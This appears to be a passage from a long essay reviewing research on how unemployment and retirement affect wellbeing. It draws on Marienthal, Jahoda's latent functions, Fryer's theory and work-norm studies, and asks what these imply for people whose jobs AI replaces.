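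The women had also lost factory jobs, but they still had households to run. Poverty made that harder because they had to mend clothes they could no longer replace. They spent 75 of every 100 mornings on housework. Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid but not really unemployed, and found no sign that they had lost their sense of time.

But the women wanted the factory back, including some who remembered doing housework half the night after a shift. One of them, aged 29, said it was not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Another, aged 32, missed the change of scene she got just from going to the factory. A man trained as a cobbler said he had preferred the factory even when he had a choice, because a cobbler sits all day with the same two or three people.

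It is unclear how much of this was due to the loss of work. Nobody had timed the villagers' walking while the factory was open, so we know that the men walked more slowly than the women but not whether they had slowed down. Sixty people, mostly young, had emigrated since 1930, and those who stayed may have been less energetic to begin with. In 1971 Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had never explained how it chose its samples and had sorted families into types by intuition. The library and club figures are stronger evidence because they compare the village with itself a few years earlier.

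### Jahoda's five latent functions

About fifty years later, Jahoda turned what she had seen into a theory. She borrowed the sociologist Robert Merton's distinction between an institution's manifest functions, which people intend, and its latent functions, which they do not. The manifest function of a job is to earn a living. Jahoda held that a job also has five latent functions, and *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) sets them out as follows. Each matches something in Marienthal.

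- **Time structure.** School and then work divide up people's days from early childhood, and few learn to do it for themselves. The man who wrote that midday came around had lost this.
- **Social contact.** Almost any job brings regular contact with people outside the family. The woman who felt stuck alone between her four walls had lost this.
- **Shared purpose.** A job makes people feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves. In Marienthal the park beside the factory became a wilderness, although nearly everyone had time to look after it.
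- **Status.** Others respect a person who has a job, almost whatever the job is. When the researchers' form asked for an occupation, 52% of the men wrote "unemployed".
- **Regular activity.** Jahoda assumed that people tend to be idle unless somebody else sets them goals.

Jahoda thought that people have these needs in every society, and that they suffer when the needs go unmet, much as they do without sleep. She also made the stronger claim that, although hobbies, family life and volunteering can meet some of the five, only employment meets enough of them, regularly enough, for most people. People who need the pay have to turn up even when they would rather stay at home, as a member of a choir could, and so they get company and routine without having to look for them.

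If that is right, a generous basic income would replace the money people work for, but not the other things they get from a job without seeking them. It would also remove the pressure that makes people go to work. When Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933, Austria's new authoritarian regime was pushing unemployed people into a work scheme. She detested the regime and opposed nearly everything else it did, but she defended the scheme because she thought that only work of some kind could lift people out of their resignation.

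A job, or training for one, may also give people a future they can picture, a benefit that her list leaves out. The researchers offered a pair of new trousers for the best essay by a young person on "How I see my future", and only fifteen entered. The five apprentices wrote about definite plans, such as a course in cutting cloth followed by a job in a good tailoring firm. The others hoped for socialism or a better world, but wrote nothing about their own part in it. Fifteen essays are only weak evidence for this benefit.

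### Fryer's objection

The psychologist David Fryer thought Jahoda had the emphasis wrong. In his 1986 agency restriction theory, he argued that people want to plan and shape their own lives, and that unemployment harms them by making them poor and insecure. Someone who doesn't know whether they can pay next month's rent can't plan much. On this view, lack of money causes an unemployed person's empty days. Fryer also doubted that people get the latent benefits mainly from paid employment. He and a colleague had studied a group of unemployed people who were coping well.

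If Fryer is right, most people who lose their jobs to AI but have plenty of money should do well, because they will be able to make plans again, whereas Jahoda's theory implies that most of them will struggle however much money they have.

Marienthal is weaker evidence for Jahoda's view than its fame suggests, because the villagers were desperately poor. One family of seven spent 43 of its 49 schillings a fortnight on food. The day before the relief payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren had only dry bread for their packed lunch or nothing at all, compared with 2 the day after. Some children could not leave the house in wet weather because they had no proper shoes. When a dog or cat disappeared, its owner assumed that somebody had eaten it.

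The relief system also punished activity, because anyone who did paid work lost their payments. One man lost his for making a little money playing the mouth organ, and a labourer lost his for helping to fell trees in return for firewood. So these rules caused some of the idleness in Marienthal. A basic income has no such rule, and people who received one could try small jobs and odd businesses without losing it.

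The researchers' own figures show how much money mattered. They sorted the families into four groups by attitude. "Unbroken" families still made plans and looked for work. "Resigned" ones kept the house in order but expected nothing. Families "in despair" did the same but were deeply depressed, and "apathetic" ones had stopped trying. The researchers estimated that 23% of the village was unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% in despair or apathetic. Average monthly income, adjusted for family size and ages, was 34 schillings in unbroken families, 30 in resigned ones, 25 in those in despair and 19 in apathetic ones.

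Fryer would expect this pattern. Cause could also run the other way, since a man who drinks or never looks for work may lose his claim to relief. But the amount of relief depended mostly on things a family's attitude could not change, such as past wages, citizenship and the number of children, so income probably caused some of the difference in attitude.

Two of the families fit Jahoda's theory better. Each was a couple with two children and a vegetable plot, living on about 42 schillings a fortnight. In one, the husband had led the factory's works council and still held a political post. People kept coming to him for advice, he altered the family's clothes himself, and he found life quite bearable. In the other, the husband had been proud of his ability and sure he would never lose his job. He sent 130 applications in his first year of unemployment and got no replies. He now spent half the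 day in bed, partly to save on breakfast and heating, and hardly saw anyone. Despite their nearly equal incomes, the first family was unbroken and the second was in despair. The first man had kept some purpose, company and respect without a job, although he may simply have been the more cheerful man.

Other comparisons within the village give mixed evidence. The men had lost their pay and much of what Jahoda lists, while the women had lost their pay and their workmates but still had plenty to do. The women kept their sense of time, so poverty alone does not seem to destroy it. The children had lost none of the five directly, because they still had school. But the Christmas presents they wished for would have cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 for children in nearby villages, and nearly a third wrote about what they would have asked for if their parents had had work. Their resignation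 came from poverty, or from living with resigned parents.

### Setting the two theories against each other

Later researchers tried to separate the theories with questionnaires. Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, asked 248 unemployed people about their wellbeing, finances and access to each of the five latent benefits. Loss of status appeared especially harmful, whereas Jahoda had thought time structure was the most important of the five. In another study of unemployed people, *The role of satisfaction with occupational status, neuroticism, financial strain*, financial strain and the latent benefits each helped to predict distress even after the researchers controlled for anxious temperament, which also predicted distress.

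Single studies of this kind are small and often disagree, so Paul and colleagues pooled 106 of them, published between 1980 and 2019. The first column of the table shows how much less of each benefit unemployed people have than employed people, in standard deviations. The second shows how closely each benefit is linked to good mental health when a person's other five benefits are the same. The last column multiplies these two numbers and gives the result as a share of the total, as a rough guide to how much each loss contributes to the worse mental health of the unemployed.

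| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed | Link with mental health, other benefits equal | Share of the predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3% |

Money is more strongly linked with mental health than any single latent benefit, which supports Fryer. Paul and colleagues point out that Jahoda was too optimistic in expecting modern welfare states to protect people from the worst psychological effects of poverty. But the five latent benefits together account for about two-thirds of the predicted harm, which supports Jahoda. That is less than the 84% to 94% that Winkelmann and Winkelmann's method did not attribute to income. A lower figure is to be expected, because these questionnaires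 count worries about money as financial harm and that method did not.

Social contact shows the smallest gap between employed and unemployed people, and its link with mental health almost disappears when the other benefits are held equal. Only regular activity has a weaker link. This is surprising, because many people would name their colleagues first if asked what they would miss about work. One reason may be that unemployed people do see others. The men of Marienthal talked for hours on the bridge and in the club, but they lacked a shared task, which a questionnaire would count under purpose. The estimates are also imprecise. The gap for contact could plausibly be as large as 0.52 and the gap for purpose as small as 0.26, so contact may have the larger gap. Even if the average gap is small, some people, for example some who live alone, may depend on their workplace for nearly all their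 company.

Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled 90 sources covering 69,723 people to test both theories together, and also concluded that each is partly right. Differences in money and in every latent benefit except activity were enough to account for the greater distress of unemployed people. Purpose, status and financial strain accounted for only part of the gap in life satisfaction, so unemployed people rate their lives lower than employed people even when they feel equally useful, respected and free of money troubles. Money was especially closely tied to life satisfaction.

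None of this proves that the benefits cause good mental health. Most of the studies asked people about their benefits and their mood at the same time, and a depressed person is likely to describe their days as shapeless and themselves as useless whether they have a job or not. The numbers in the table imply that unemployed people's mental health should be worse by about 0.46 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap that Gedikli and colleagues found in studies that surveyed the same people repeatedly. So the links are probably weaker than the table suggests. Paul and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured striking results, though correcting for this did not remove any of the main effects. All six benefits together explain 19% of the differences in mental health between people, and the rest could come from things like temperament, health, family and luck.

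Better evidence would come from following people into and out of work. In one such study, unemployed people felt more competent after they found jobs, and their mental health changed with that feeling. Paul and colleagues, who describe the study, suggest adding competence to Jahoda's list as a sixth latent function. It would describe what the proud man with 130 applications lost when he stopped believing he was good at something.

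### Does it have to be a job, and a full-time one?

Jahoda's claim that almost any job provides benefits besides money has some support. In *The need for work*, a representative survey of 998 Germans, even unskilled manual workers reported more time structure, social contact, purpose and activity than people without jobs did. But people out of the labour force felt about as respected as those with jobs, so low status seems to be tied more to unemployment than to not working.

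Her claim that only employment supplies enough of the benefits has weaker support. In Paul and colleagues' data, homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the five benefits, although the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Students had only slightly less of the benefits than employed people. Paul and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that both groups are close to employment, since many parents at home are on leave from a job and universities set deadlines and timetables much as employers do.

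That defence makes the theory hard to refute, because any way of life that supplied the five benefits would start to look like a job. A simpler reading is that people need something outside themselves that makes regular demands on them, such as a boss, a baby or an exam. If so, whether unpaid pursuits can make such demands matters a great deal for a future without jobs. Retired people are a puzzle for either reading. Their overall shortfall in the five benefits compared with employed people was 0.70, about as large as that of the unemployed, and they reported even less social contact.

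The five benefits also matter for Keynes's hope that everyone would work a few hours. Bähr and colleagues (2022) found that weekly working hours are related to both a person's finances and the latent functions, so someone who works very short hours may get less of both. But the benefits may not all shrink in proportion to hours. Somebody who works two days a week still has an occupation and colleagues, though their other five days are no more structured than those of a person without a job. Status, structure and purpose seem to matter much more than the amount of activity, so a short week could plausibly provide more than a proportional share of the benefit.

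### When a machine could do the job

All this evidence comes from people whose work somebody needed. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks what happens when people keep their jobs but nobody needs their work any more. He assumes that workers care about two things besides pay: producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. A machine that can do the same task leaves the first intact, since the patients still recover or the bread still gets baked, but it weakens the second even if nobody ever switches it on.

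Suppose a hospital interpreter would do her job for $40,000 a year, partly because she knows that patients depend on her. Then a company builds a machine that interprets equally well and costs $45,000 a year to run. At first, the hospital has no reason to buy it. But the interpreter now knows that her patients would manage without her, which makes the job worth $8,000 a year less to her. If she can easily find other work, the hospital has to pay her $48,000 to keep her. The machine is then cheaper, because its existence made her job less meaningful to her.

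The machine costs $45,000 to run, and the developer can charge the hospital almost $48,000 for it, making a profit of nearly $3,000. But before the machine existed, the interpreting cost only $40,000, counting everything the interpreter gave up to do it, so society is now $5,000 worse off. Gans calls this loss a "meaning externality", an externality being a cost that falls on people who didn't cause it. He says a developer might also profit from demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration alone makes human work feel less necessary. Unlike a technical improvement to the machine, this publicity weakens the human alternative without improving what people get.

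If an existing contract fixes the interpreter's pay, she may bear the loss herself. Suppose she earns $50,000 for work she would have done for $40,000. If the job loses meaning that she values at $8,000, she will still stay, and the hospital will pay nothing extra. If she earned only $45,000, she would bear $5,000 of the loss, and the hospital would have to pay her $3,000 more or lose her. Someone who looked only at employment or wages would notice little or nothing.

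Gans also argues that developers have a reason to automate meaningful work. Although people accept lower pay for jobs they find meaningful, which should make those jobs less attractive to automate, a machine that removes the meaning also removes this wage discount, and the developer can charge for the difference. Developers may therefore automate a meaningful, low-paid task before a duller, better-paid one.

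The richer AI makes people, the more likely they would be to quit jobs that it has made feel pointless. With a basic income of $150,000, Omar, who likes his work, would do his job for as little as $15,800 a year, so he gladly keeps it at $50,000. Suppose a capable machine reduces the non-money benefits of his job by 0.2 in the earlier model, raising his d − m from 0.1 to 0.3. His reservation wage would rise to about $52,500 and he would quit, even though his employer had not bought the machine or cut his pay or hours. With a basic income of only $20,000, he would need just $7,000 to stay, so he would keep working but enjoy it less.

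Gans's paper is a theoretical model, so it shows what would follow if workers feel this way, not how many do. Balwit would reply that people can value an activity even if others do it better, as she values ballet and counselling her friends. But she does those things for their own sake or for people she loves, and it is harder to imagine feeling the same about processing insurance claims.

The loss would also affect Jahoda's five functions unequally. A hospital interpreter whom a machine could replace still has to be at work by eight and still has lunch with the nurses. Her sense of purpose is most at risk. She may also lose status if others come to see her job as a favour to her, though Gans does not claim this. In the table above, purpose and status make up about three-fifths of the harm that money does not explain. Some economists propose that governments guarantee everyone a job if AI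 leaves too few. Such jobs could give people a timetable and colleagues whatever machines can do, but they would give much less purpose if everybody knew the work existed for the workers' sake.

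## Why do most retirees fare better than the unemployed?

Paul and colleagues found that retirees lack Jahoda's five benefits of work about as much as unemployed people do, yet most retirees are satisfied with their lives. Balwit and other hopeful writers see this as a sign that people can live well without jobs. But most retirees chose to stop working, they have a pension for life, and nobody expects them to work. AI could leave people with a secure income but no choice about stopping, and others might still expect them to work, so it matters which of these differences protects retirees.

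### The usual course

Chan and colleagues report that more than 90% of retirees in several large American surveys were satisfied with their lives. Americans over 60, some of whom still work, rate their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10. That is close to the national average of 7.7, even though health and income tend to fall at that age.

The psychologist Mo Wang (2007) used American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly to track how their wellbeing changed as they retired. About 70% hardly changed, about 25% became less happy and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. According to *Employment, late-life work, retirement, and well-being in Europe and the United States* (Nikolova and Graham, 2014), many of those who improved had disliked their jobs, while those who became less happy and then recovered had lost an identity and a status. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell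 and stayed down. But the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so they left out anyone who retired in a bad state and died soon afterwards.

German figures are similar. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, used the same yearly survey as Winkelmann and Winkelmann, but with interviews up to 2009. Among 2,115 people who went straight from a job into retirement, average life satisfaction was 7.17 in the last interview before they retired and 7.16 in the first one after. About 31% gave a higher rating, 31% a lower one and 38% the same. Some of those changes are noise, since people's answers often vary from year to year anyway.

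So much extra free time does not make people more satisfied. Research by Steffen Rätzel, cited by Hetschko and colleagues, may explain why. He found that life satisfaction first rises with working hours and then falls. A person who gives up a full working week loses the first few hours, which raise satisfaction, as well as the last few, which lower it, and so can end up about as satisfied as before. This fits Keynes's hunch that people would be most content with a little work.

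Retirees do better in some places than in others. Nikolova and Graham report that retirees are more satisfied than the average person in the United States, about as satisfied in Latin America and less satisfied in Russia. They attribute such differences to how generous pensions are and what each society expects of retired people.

### Telling retirement apart from poor health

Many people retire because they are ill, which makes retirement look more harmful than it is. Others retire early because they are rich, which makes it look better. Economists often avoid both problems by using pension ages, which governments set without regard to any one person's health.

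Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one country pays pensions from age 60 and another from 63. At 61, 60% of people in the first country have retired, against 20% in the second, and people in the first remember 0.4 fewer words from a list on average. If the countries are otherwise alike, in schooling for example, and the pension age affects memory only by leading people to retire, then the extra 40 retirees in every hundred account for the whole difference. Retiring therefore lowered their recall by an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or one word. This estimate applies only to people who retired because a pension became available.

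Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis used differences between countries' retirement policies in this way. They concluded that early retirement causes a significant loss of cognitive ability, perhaps because people lose mental skills they stop using. Chan and colleagues add that later studies found the same within the United States and within Britain, and differences between countries cannot explain those results. The loss seems to be greater for men than for women.

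Retirement may also shorten some lives. The economists Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore examined American deaths around the age of 62, when people can first claim a Social Security pension. Men's deaths rose by about 2% just after that age, while the rise among women was smaller and uncertain. Only some men stop work at 62, so the effect on those who do must be larger. If one in ten did, and only their risk changed, it would have risen by about 20%. That would be a serious increase, but much smaller than the one among Danish men in the year their workplaces closed.

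Other measures look better. In the German survey, people's satisfaction with their health rose slightly in the year they retired, from 6.01 to 6.15 out of 10. In Europe, depression is about as common among men in their late sixties, most of whom have retired, as among employed men of 50.

People's sense of purpose falls a little on average after they retire, but the change depends on the job they leave. Those who had physically demanding work and little control over it often gain purpose. A roofer with a bad back may have more energy for his grandchildren and his church, while a surgeon may never again do anything that feels as important. If AI replaces the work people find most absorbing, the surgeon is the better comparison for those who lose their jobs.

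### Chosen and forced retirement

Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced to stop working, usually because of bad health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. In several countries, these retirees report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after adjustment for earlier health, income, type of job and other life events. People who retire to pursue an interest or see more of their families do not show the steep decline in mental health that often follows a layoff or pressure from an employer. Chan and colleagues conclude that forced retirement is much like unemployment, and that choice is a major reason why most retirees do well.

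Choice seems to matter for people who keep working, too. Nikolova and Graham used Gallup surveys from nine European countries and the United States to compare older workers with similar retirees. People who worked full-time or part-time by choice had higher wellbeing than the retirees, but part-time workers who wanted full-time work and the self-employed did not. This is evidence against the idea that retirement is the best way to spend one's later years. However, Gallup interviewed different people each year, and cheerful, energetic people may be more likely to keep working, a difference that matching on age or income cannot fully correct.

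The evidence on forced retirement has a similar weakness. Retirees judge for themselves whether their retirement was forced, and depressed people may be more likely to remember it as forced. Illness also forces many people to retire, and it makes people unhappy whether or not they work. In Hetschko and colleagues' data, each one-point fall in a new retiree's satisfaction with their health went with a fall of 0.2 points in life satisfaction. Someone whose health rating dropped from 7 to 3 would lose about 0.8 points, two-thirds of what Winkelmann and Winkelmann found that men lose when they become unemployed. Researchers adjust for health, but surveys measure it crudely, so illness could explain much of the remaining gap.

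German findings on forced retirement conflict. Nikolova and Graham cite research in which involuntary retirement lowered wellbeing in Germany and the United States. *Subjective well-being around retirement*, a paper from the Dutch pension research network Netspar, uses German survey data and finds that neither voluntary nor involuntary retirement significantly affected life satisfaction, although unemployment did. Both findings could be roughly right if forced retirees are unhappy for a while and then recover, as about a quarter of Wang's retirees did. Unemployed people seldom recover while they remain unemployed.

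Money probably explains part of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. When German workers retired, their household incomes fell only 3.3% in the first year, because pensions and the earnings of others in the household replaced most of their pay. Germans who become unemployed lose an estimated 40% to 50% of their previous income. In the figures from Paul and colleagues, money accounted for about a third of the predicted harm of unemployment, and the typical German retiree avoids nearly all of that financial harm.

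### Where the 64% comes from

Said thinks choice protects people much less. He writes that people who stop work voluntarily lose 64% as much life satisfaction as people who stop involuntarily, and concludes that humiliation cannot be the main problem. The figure matches Winkelmann and Winkelmann's comparison of West German men aged 20 to 64 who had all registered as unemployed after leaving a job.

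That comparison leaves out women, and men who retired, went back to college or stayed at home with their children without registering as unemployed. Winkelmann and Winkelmann did not expect men who were unemployed by choice to become less satisfied. They suggested in a note that some of these men had left their jobs willingly but could not find another by the time of the interview.

The percentage is also very uncertain. Given the margins of error in both averages, it could plausibly be as low as about 15% or a little above 100%. *Life satisfaction and unemployment* (Hajek, 2013) used later years of the same survey, 1998 to 2009, and found that involuntary departures noticeably reduced satisfaction but voluntary ones did not. People who left a job with poor prospects of finding another also became less satisfied, which fits the suggestion that a resignation hurts when it leads to unwanted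 unemployment.

Retirement is a better test of Said's claim, because most people who retire mean to stop working for good. If stopping work by choice reduced satisfaction 64% as much as losing a job does, people who retired from work should have become about 0.9 points less satisfied. On average, the 2,115 German retirees became 0.01 points less satisfied. Said could answer that retirement is a special case because society approves of it, and might not approve of a person who quit at 35 to live on savings. But he would then be conceding that other people's expectations matter, which he was arguing against.

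### Retiring from unemployment

If retirees do well because nobody expects them to work, unemployed people should feel better once they retire, even though retiring gives them no extra free time and hardly any extra money. Hetschko and colleagues tested this on 696 Germans who had been unemployed in at least their last two interviews before retiring.

Their reasoning follows a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people gain or lose wellbeing according to how well they fit the norms for their social group. People of working age ought to have a job, and people of retirement age need not. Hetschko and colleagues write I for the wellbeing a person gets from fitting the norm, and assume that

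I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, no job) > I(working age, no job)

Retirement should make unemployed people more satisfied, because they go from breaking the norm to meeting it, but it should not much change the satisfaction of people with jobs, who meet the norm before and after.

The average life satisfaction of the long-term unemployed rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired. About 43% gave a higher rating than before and 27% a lower one. Their household income, adjusted for family size, rose by only 6%. Long-term unemployed men who had not been unemployed earlier in life gained 0.41 points more when they retired than similar men who retired from a job, even after adjustment for changes in income, health and family.

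Retiring also ends the search for work, which was the worst part of the day for the unemployed people Knabe and colleagues interviewed. People who had been looking for a job just before they retired gained about 0.4 points more than those who had not, though that estimate is imprecise. But men who had not been looking still gained 0.41, so the end of job hunting cannot be the whole explanation.

This also tests whether people need to choose retirement to benefit from it. Germans on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so many of the 696 probably had no say in when they retired. They still became more satisfied. Hetschko and colleagues later found an even larger gain among those for whom retirement came as an outside event. However, the researchers had left out everyone who said they still intended to work, about 6% of the unemployed retirees. So the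 rules may have forced many of these people to retire, but they had all accepted it.

The table sets these results beside Winkelmann and Winkelmann's, which come from the same survey in earlier years.

| Change in a person's position | Did they choose it? | Do others then expect them to work? | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a job to retirement | Mostly | No | −0.01 |
| From a job they left to unemployment | At first | Yes | −0.89 |
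| From a job they lost to unemployment | No | Yes | −1.40 |
| From long-term unemployment to retirement | Often not | No | +0.35 |

The work norm fits the pattern better than choice does. People became much less satisfied when they entered a situation where others expected them to work, but not when they retired. Choice may explain why men who quit their jobs lost less satisfaction than men who were dismissed, although that difference could be due to chance.

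It is harder to say how much of the harm of unemployment comes from the norm. Hetschko and colleagues first called failure to meet the norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of wellbeing. They argued that missing routine and company cannot matter much in the long run, because satisfaction recovers at retirement even though retirement does not bring them back. VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*, their summary for a wider audience, attributes most of the long-term harm to the loss of identity. A later presentation says only that the loss of identity explains the fall in wellbeing "at least to some extent".

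The cautious version seems right. The gain of 0.35 is less than a third of what men typically lose when they become unemployed. After retiring, the long-term unemployed were still 0.7 points less satisfied than other retirees. Most of that gap probably reflects earlier differences between the two groups, because those who had a job three years before retiring already rated their lives about a point lower then than people who worked until retirement. They also had worse health and lower incomes, and 38% had been unemployed for a year or more earlier in life, compared with 7% of the others.

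Unemployment also did less harm just before retirement than at other times. When Hetschko and colleagues compared each man's satisfaction across years, unemployment just before retirement lowered it by 0.29 points, and other spells lowered it by 0.64. Many Germans over 58 could draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so they may already have felt half-retired. Recovery from this milder unemployment is therefore weaker evidence of how a person dismissed at 40 would fare.

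A pension might also bring relief for reasons unrelated to what others think. It does not run out, and retired people no longer have to deal with the benefits office or wonder whether anyone will hire them. Women who had never been unemployed before their final spell gained almost nothing from retiring, which fits the norm explanation if people in those generations minded less whether a woman had a job. But women with earlier spells of unemployment gained 0.36 points, and the norm explanation does not account for this difference.

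### When other men retire

van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, looked for the same relief in men whose own circumstances had not changed, because they had neither started work nor begun to draw a pension. They used surveys of people over 50 in ten European countries. They counted a man as unemployed if he had no pension, no disability benefit and less than ten hours of work a week, whether or not he was looking for a job, so some of these men were strictly out of the labour force. Their measure of depression was a list of twelve symptoms, such as poor sleep, guilt and tearfulness, on which four or more suggest a mood disorder.

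Each country has an early retirement age, the youngest at which people can draw a public pension, usually at a reduced rate. In the study, it ranged from 56 to 64 and changed between generations in several countries. Many people retire when they reach it, so after an unemployed man passes it, more and more men his age have no job either. The researchers followed the same men over time and compared how depression changed among those who had passed the age and those who had not.

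Among unemployed men, passing the early retirement age reduced the depression rate by 23 percentage points on average. By comparison, widowed people were 10 points more likely than others to be depressed. The improvement grew as more men of the same age retired, and many of the unemployed men began to call themselves retired although they still had no pension. Employed men, men on disability benefits and women showed little or no change. The researchers found no sign that better benefits, a more secure income or friends with more free time explained the result.

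The University of Southern California, where one of the researchers works, publicised the study in 2025. Its account, Wachtel's *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, reports an 18-point fall in the first year after the early retirement age and a 37-point fall after five years. It also reports a similar pattern in American data.

The five-year figure is suspiciously large. At 50, unemployed men were 23 points more likely than employed men to be depressed, so a 37-point fall would more than close the gap. The fall is measured against an estimate of how the men would otherwise have fared, so either they ended up less likely to be depressed than men with jobs, or they would otherwise have become much more likely to be depressed as they aged. Men who began to draw a pension no longer counted as unemployed, so the five-year figure depends on those who still had neither a job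 nor a pension, who were probably few and unusual.

Even so, the result strengthens the case for the work norm. The unemployed Germans might have felt better because they had gained a pension, but these men had gained no pension. Their situation had changed because other men had stopped working and because they had reached an age at which having no job is normal.

### Losing work at 25 or 40

People often see retirement as a reward for having done one's share. An unemployed man of 62 benefits somewhat from that view, but a man of 40 does not, whatever his income. In Winkelmann and Winkelmann's study, being out of the labour force harmed men aged 30 to 49 but not men over 50. Retirees' experience is therefore weak evidence about younger people who lose their jobs while their friends keep theirs. It might be better evidence about a world where hardly anyone worked and joblessness was normal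 at any age.

Some of what protects retirees would be missing even then. Most have had decades to form friendships, learn skills and find out what they are good at, and about 60% of the Germans who retired from a job owned their homes. Some replace part of what work gave them, for example by volunteering. A woman of 25 who never finds a first job would have to build a life without any of this. The unemployed Germans recovered once they retired, which suggests that people can enjoy retirement even if their careers ended badly, but unlike her, they had had careers.

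She would also be without a job much longer. Studies of retirement follow people for perhaps ten or fifteen years. If leaving work at 61 weakens memory because people use their minds less, leaving at 25 might do more damage over a lifetime, or very little if young people find other demanding things to do. Nobody has studied this in people who had a good income and no prospect of a job.

Unlike most retirees, younger people without jobs can also still hope to find one. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that this hope keeps the unemployed unhappy, and that they recover only when it ends, as people adapt to being widowed. If so, people whose occupations AI has permanently eliminated might adapt better than those who keep applying for jobs. But Nikolova and Graham cite a study in which unemployed people who expected to return to work soon were no less happy than people in moderately secure jobs.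 A slim chance of a job may therefore be worse than either a good chance or none, and many workers would probably have only a slim chance for years while it remained unclear which jobs AI would take.

Barnett and colleagues propose that a rich, automated country could lower the pension age to 18. The European study gives some reason to think that this would do more than provide income, because official pension ages influence when people think it is acceptable to stop working. But the unemployed men's well-being improved gradually, as the men around them retired. A pension at 55 could help a laid-off 57-year-old accountant quite soon, because many people around that age would take it. A pension at 25 would probably do much less for the feelings of someone whose friends all still worked, and AI seems to have affected the youngest workers most so far.

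## Would the harm fade if most people had no job?

Balwit expects that being out of work would do much less harm if AI left almost nobody with a job. She argues that much of the harm of unemployment is shame about not working when one feels one should, and that people feel this shame because others around them have jobs. For example, a woman of 25 living on a pension today would see her friends leave for work each morning, but if almost nobody had a job, her friends would be at home too.

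A man who loses his job may feel shame for two reasons. He may think he has failed, because his employer kept his colleagues and dismissed him. He may also think that an able adult ought to have a job, however he lost his. When a whole factory closes, he has less reason to feel that he failed, but he still lives among people who work. Only widespread joblessness could weaken the belief that able adults ought to have jobs.

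### A model of the work norm

Suppose income support fully replaces a person's pay, so that lost income does no harm. Losing the job might then lower their life satisfaction by

s(1 − j) + k

Among the other people whom society expects to work, j is the share without a job. The harm from breaking the work norm is s when everyone else has a job, and it falls to zero as j approaches 100%. The harm that remains when nobody has a job is k, which could include the loss of routine, purpose or pride in a skill.

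The West German men in Winkelmann and Winkelmann's study became about 1.2 points less satisfied when they lost their jobs, and little of that drop seemed to come from lost income. The table starts from a loss of 1.2 points when 10% of others have no job, and splits that loss between s and k in two made-up ways.

| Share of others without a job | Harm if the norm matters most (s = 1.0, k = 0.3) | Harm if other losses matter most (s = 0.5, k = 0.75) |
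|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Suppose AI also made people rich enough to add 0.5 points to their life satisfaction. With 90% of people out of work, someone without a job would be 0.1 points better off than before if the norm matters most, but 0.3 points worse off if other losses matter more. With 30% out of work, they would be at least half a point worse off in either case. So the values of s and k determine whether people without jobs would be better or worse off when almost nobody works, but they make little difference while most people still work.

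The two columns are identical at 10%, so a survey of one place at one time cannot show which is closer to the truth. Researchers have to compare people who have many jobless people around them with people who have few.

### Jobless partners, households and regions

Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, used seven rounds of a British survey that followed the same people. Unemployed people had better wellbeing if their partner, others in their household or more people in their region were also unemployed. The effect was far stronger for men. The result for partners is surprising because a couple with no job usually has less money, which would be expected to make them unhappier.

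*Boon or Bane?* (Clark, Knabe and Rätzel, 2008) tested the idea with data on Germans aged 21 to 60 from 1984 to 2006. It compared the average life satisfaction of employed and unemployed men in each federal state. The gap was about 0.029 points smaller for each extra percentage point of unemployment in the state, so it was about 1.8 points where unemployment was 4% and 1.2 points where it was 24%.

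Since u is 100 times j, the line is equivalent to 2.9(1 − j) − 1.0, so s is 2.9 and k is −1.0. Taken literally, this means unemployed men would be happier than men with jobs once two-thirds of men were unemployed. But unemployment rates in the data only ran from 4% to 24%, so this prediction extends the line far beyond the data.

The estimates are very different when Clark and colleagues follow the same men over time and adjust for income and family circumstances. When a state's unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, employed men became 0.17 points less satisfied, while unemployed men became 0.02 points more satisfied, a change indistinguishable from zero. The gap in satisfaction between the two groups narrowed almost entirely because employed men became less satisfied.

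| Estimate for German men | s | k |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between employed and unemployed men in the same state | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| Same men over time, compared with employed men in the same state | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Same men over time, counting only the change in unemployed men's own satisfaction | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The last row is the most relevant for a man who loses his job to AI, because he gains nothing from his employed neighbours becoming unhappier. But it may understate s. Higher unemployment makes it harder to find work, which should have made unemployed men less satisfied, and a weaker norm may have offset this. The estimate is also imprecise enough that s could plausibly be as high as 1.6. A companion paper by the same economists, *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany* (2008), found that higher unemployment made unemployed men slightly less satisfied under one statistical method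 and slightly more satisfied under another.

The data on women do not support the argument that the harm would fade. The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed German women grew with regional unemployment, from about 0.9 points at a rate of 4% to 1.3 points at 24%. Unemployed women became 0.27 points less satisfied for each rise of 10 percentage points in regional unemployment.

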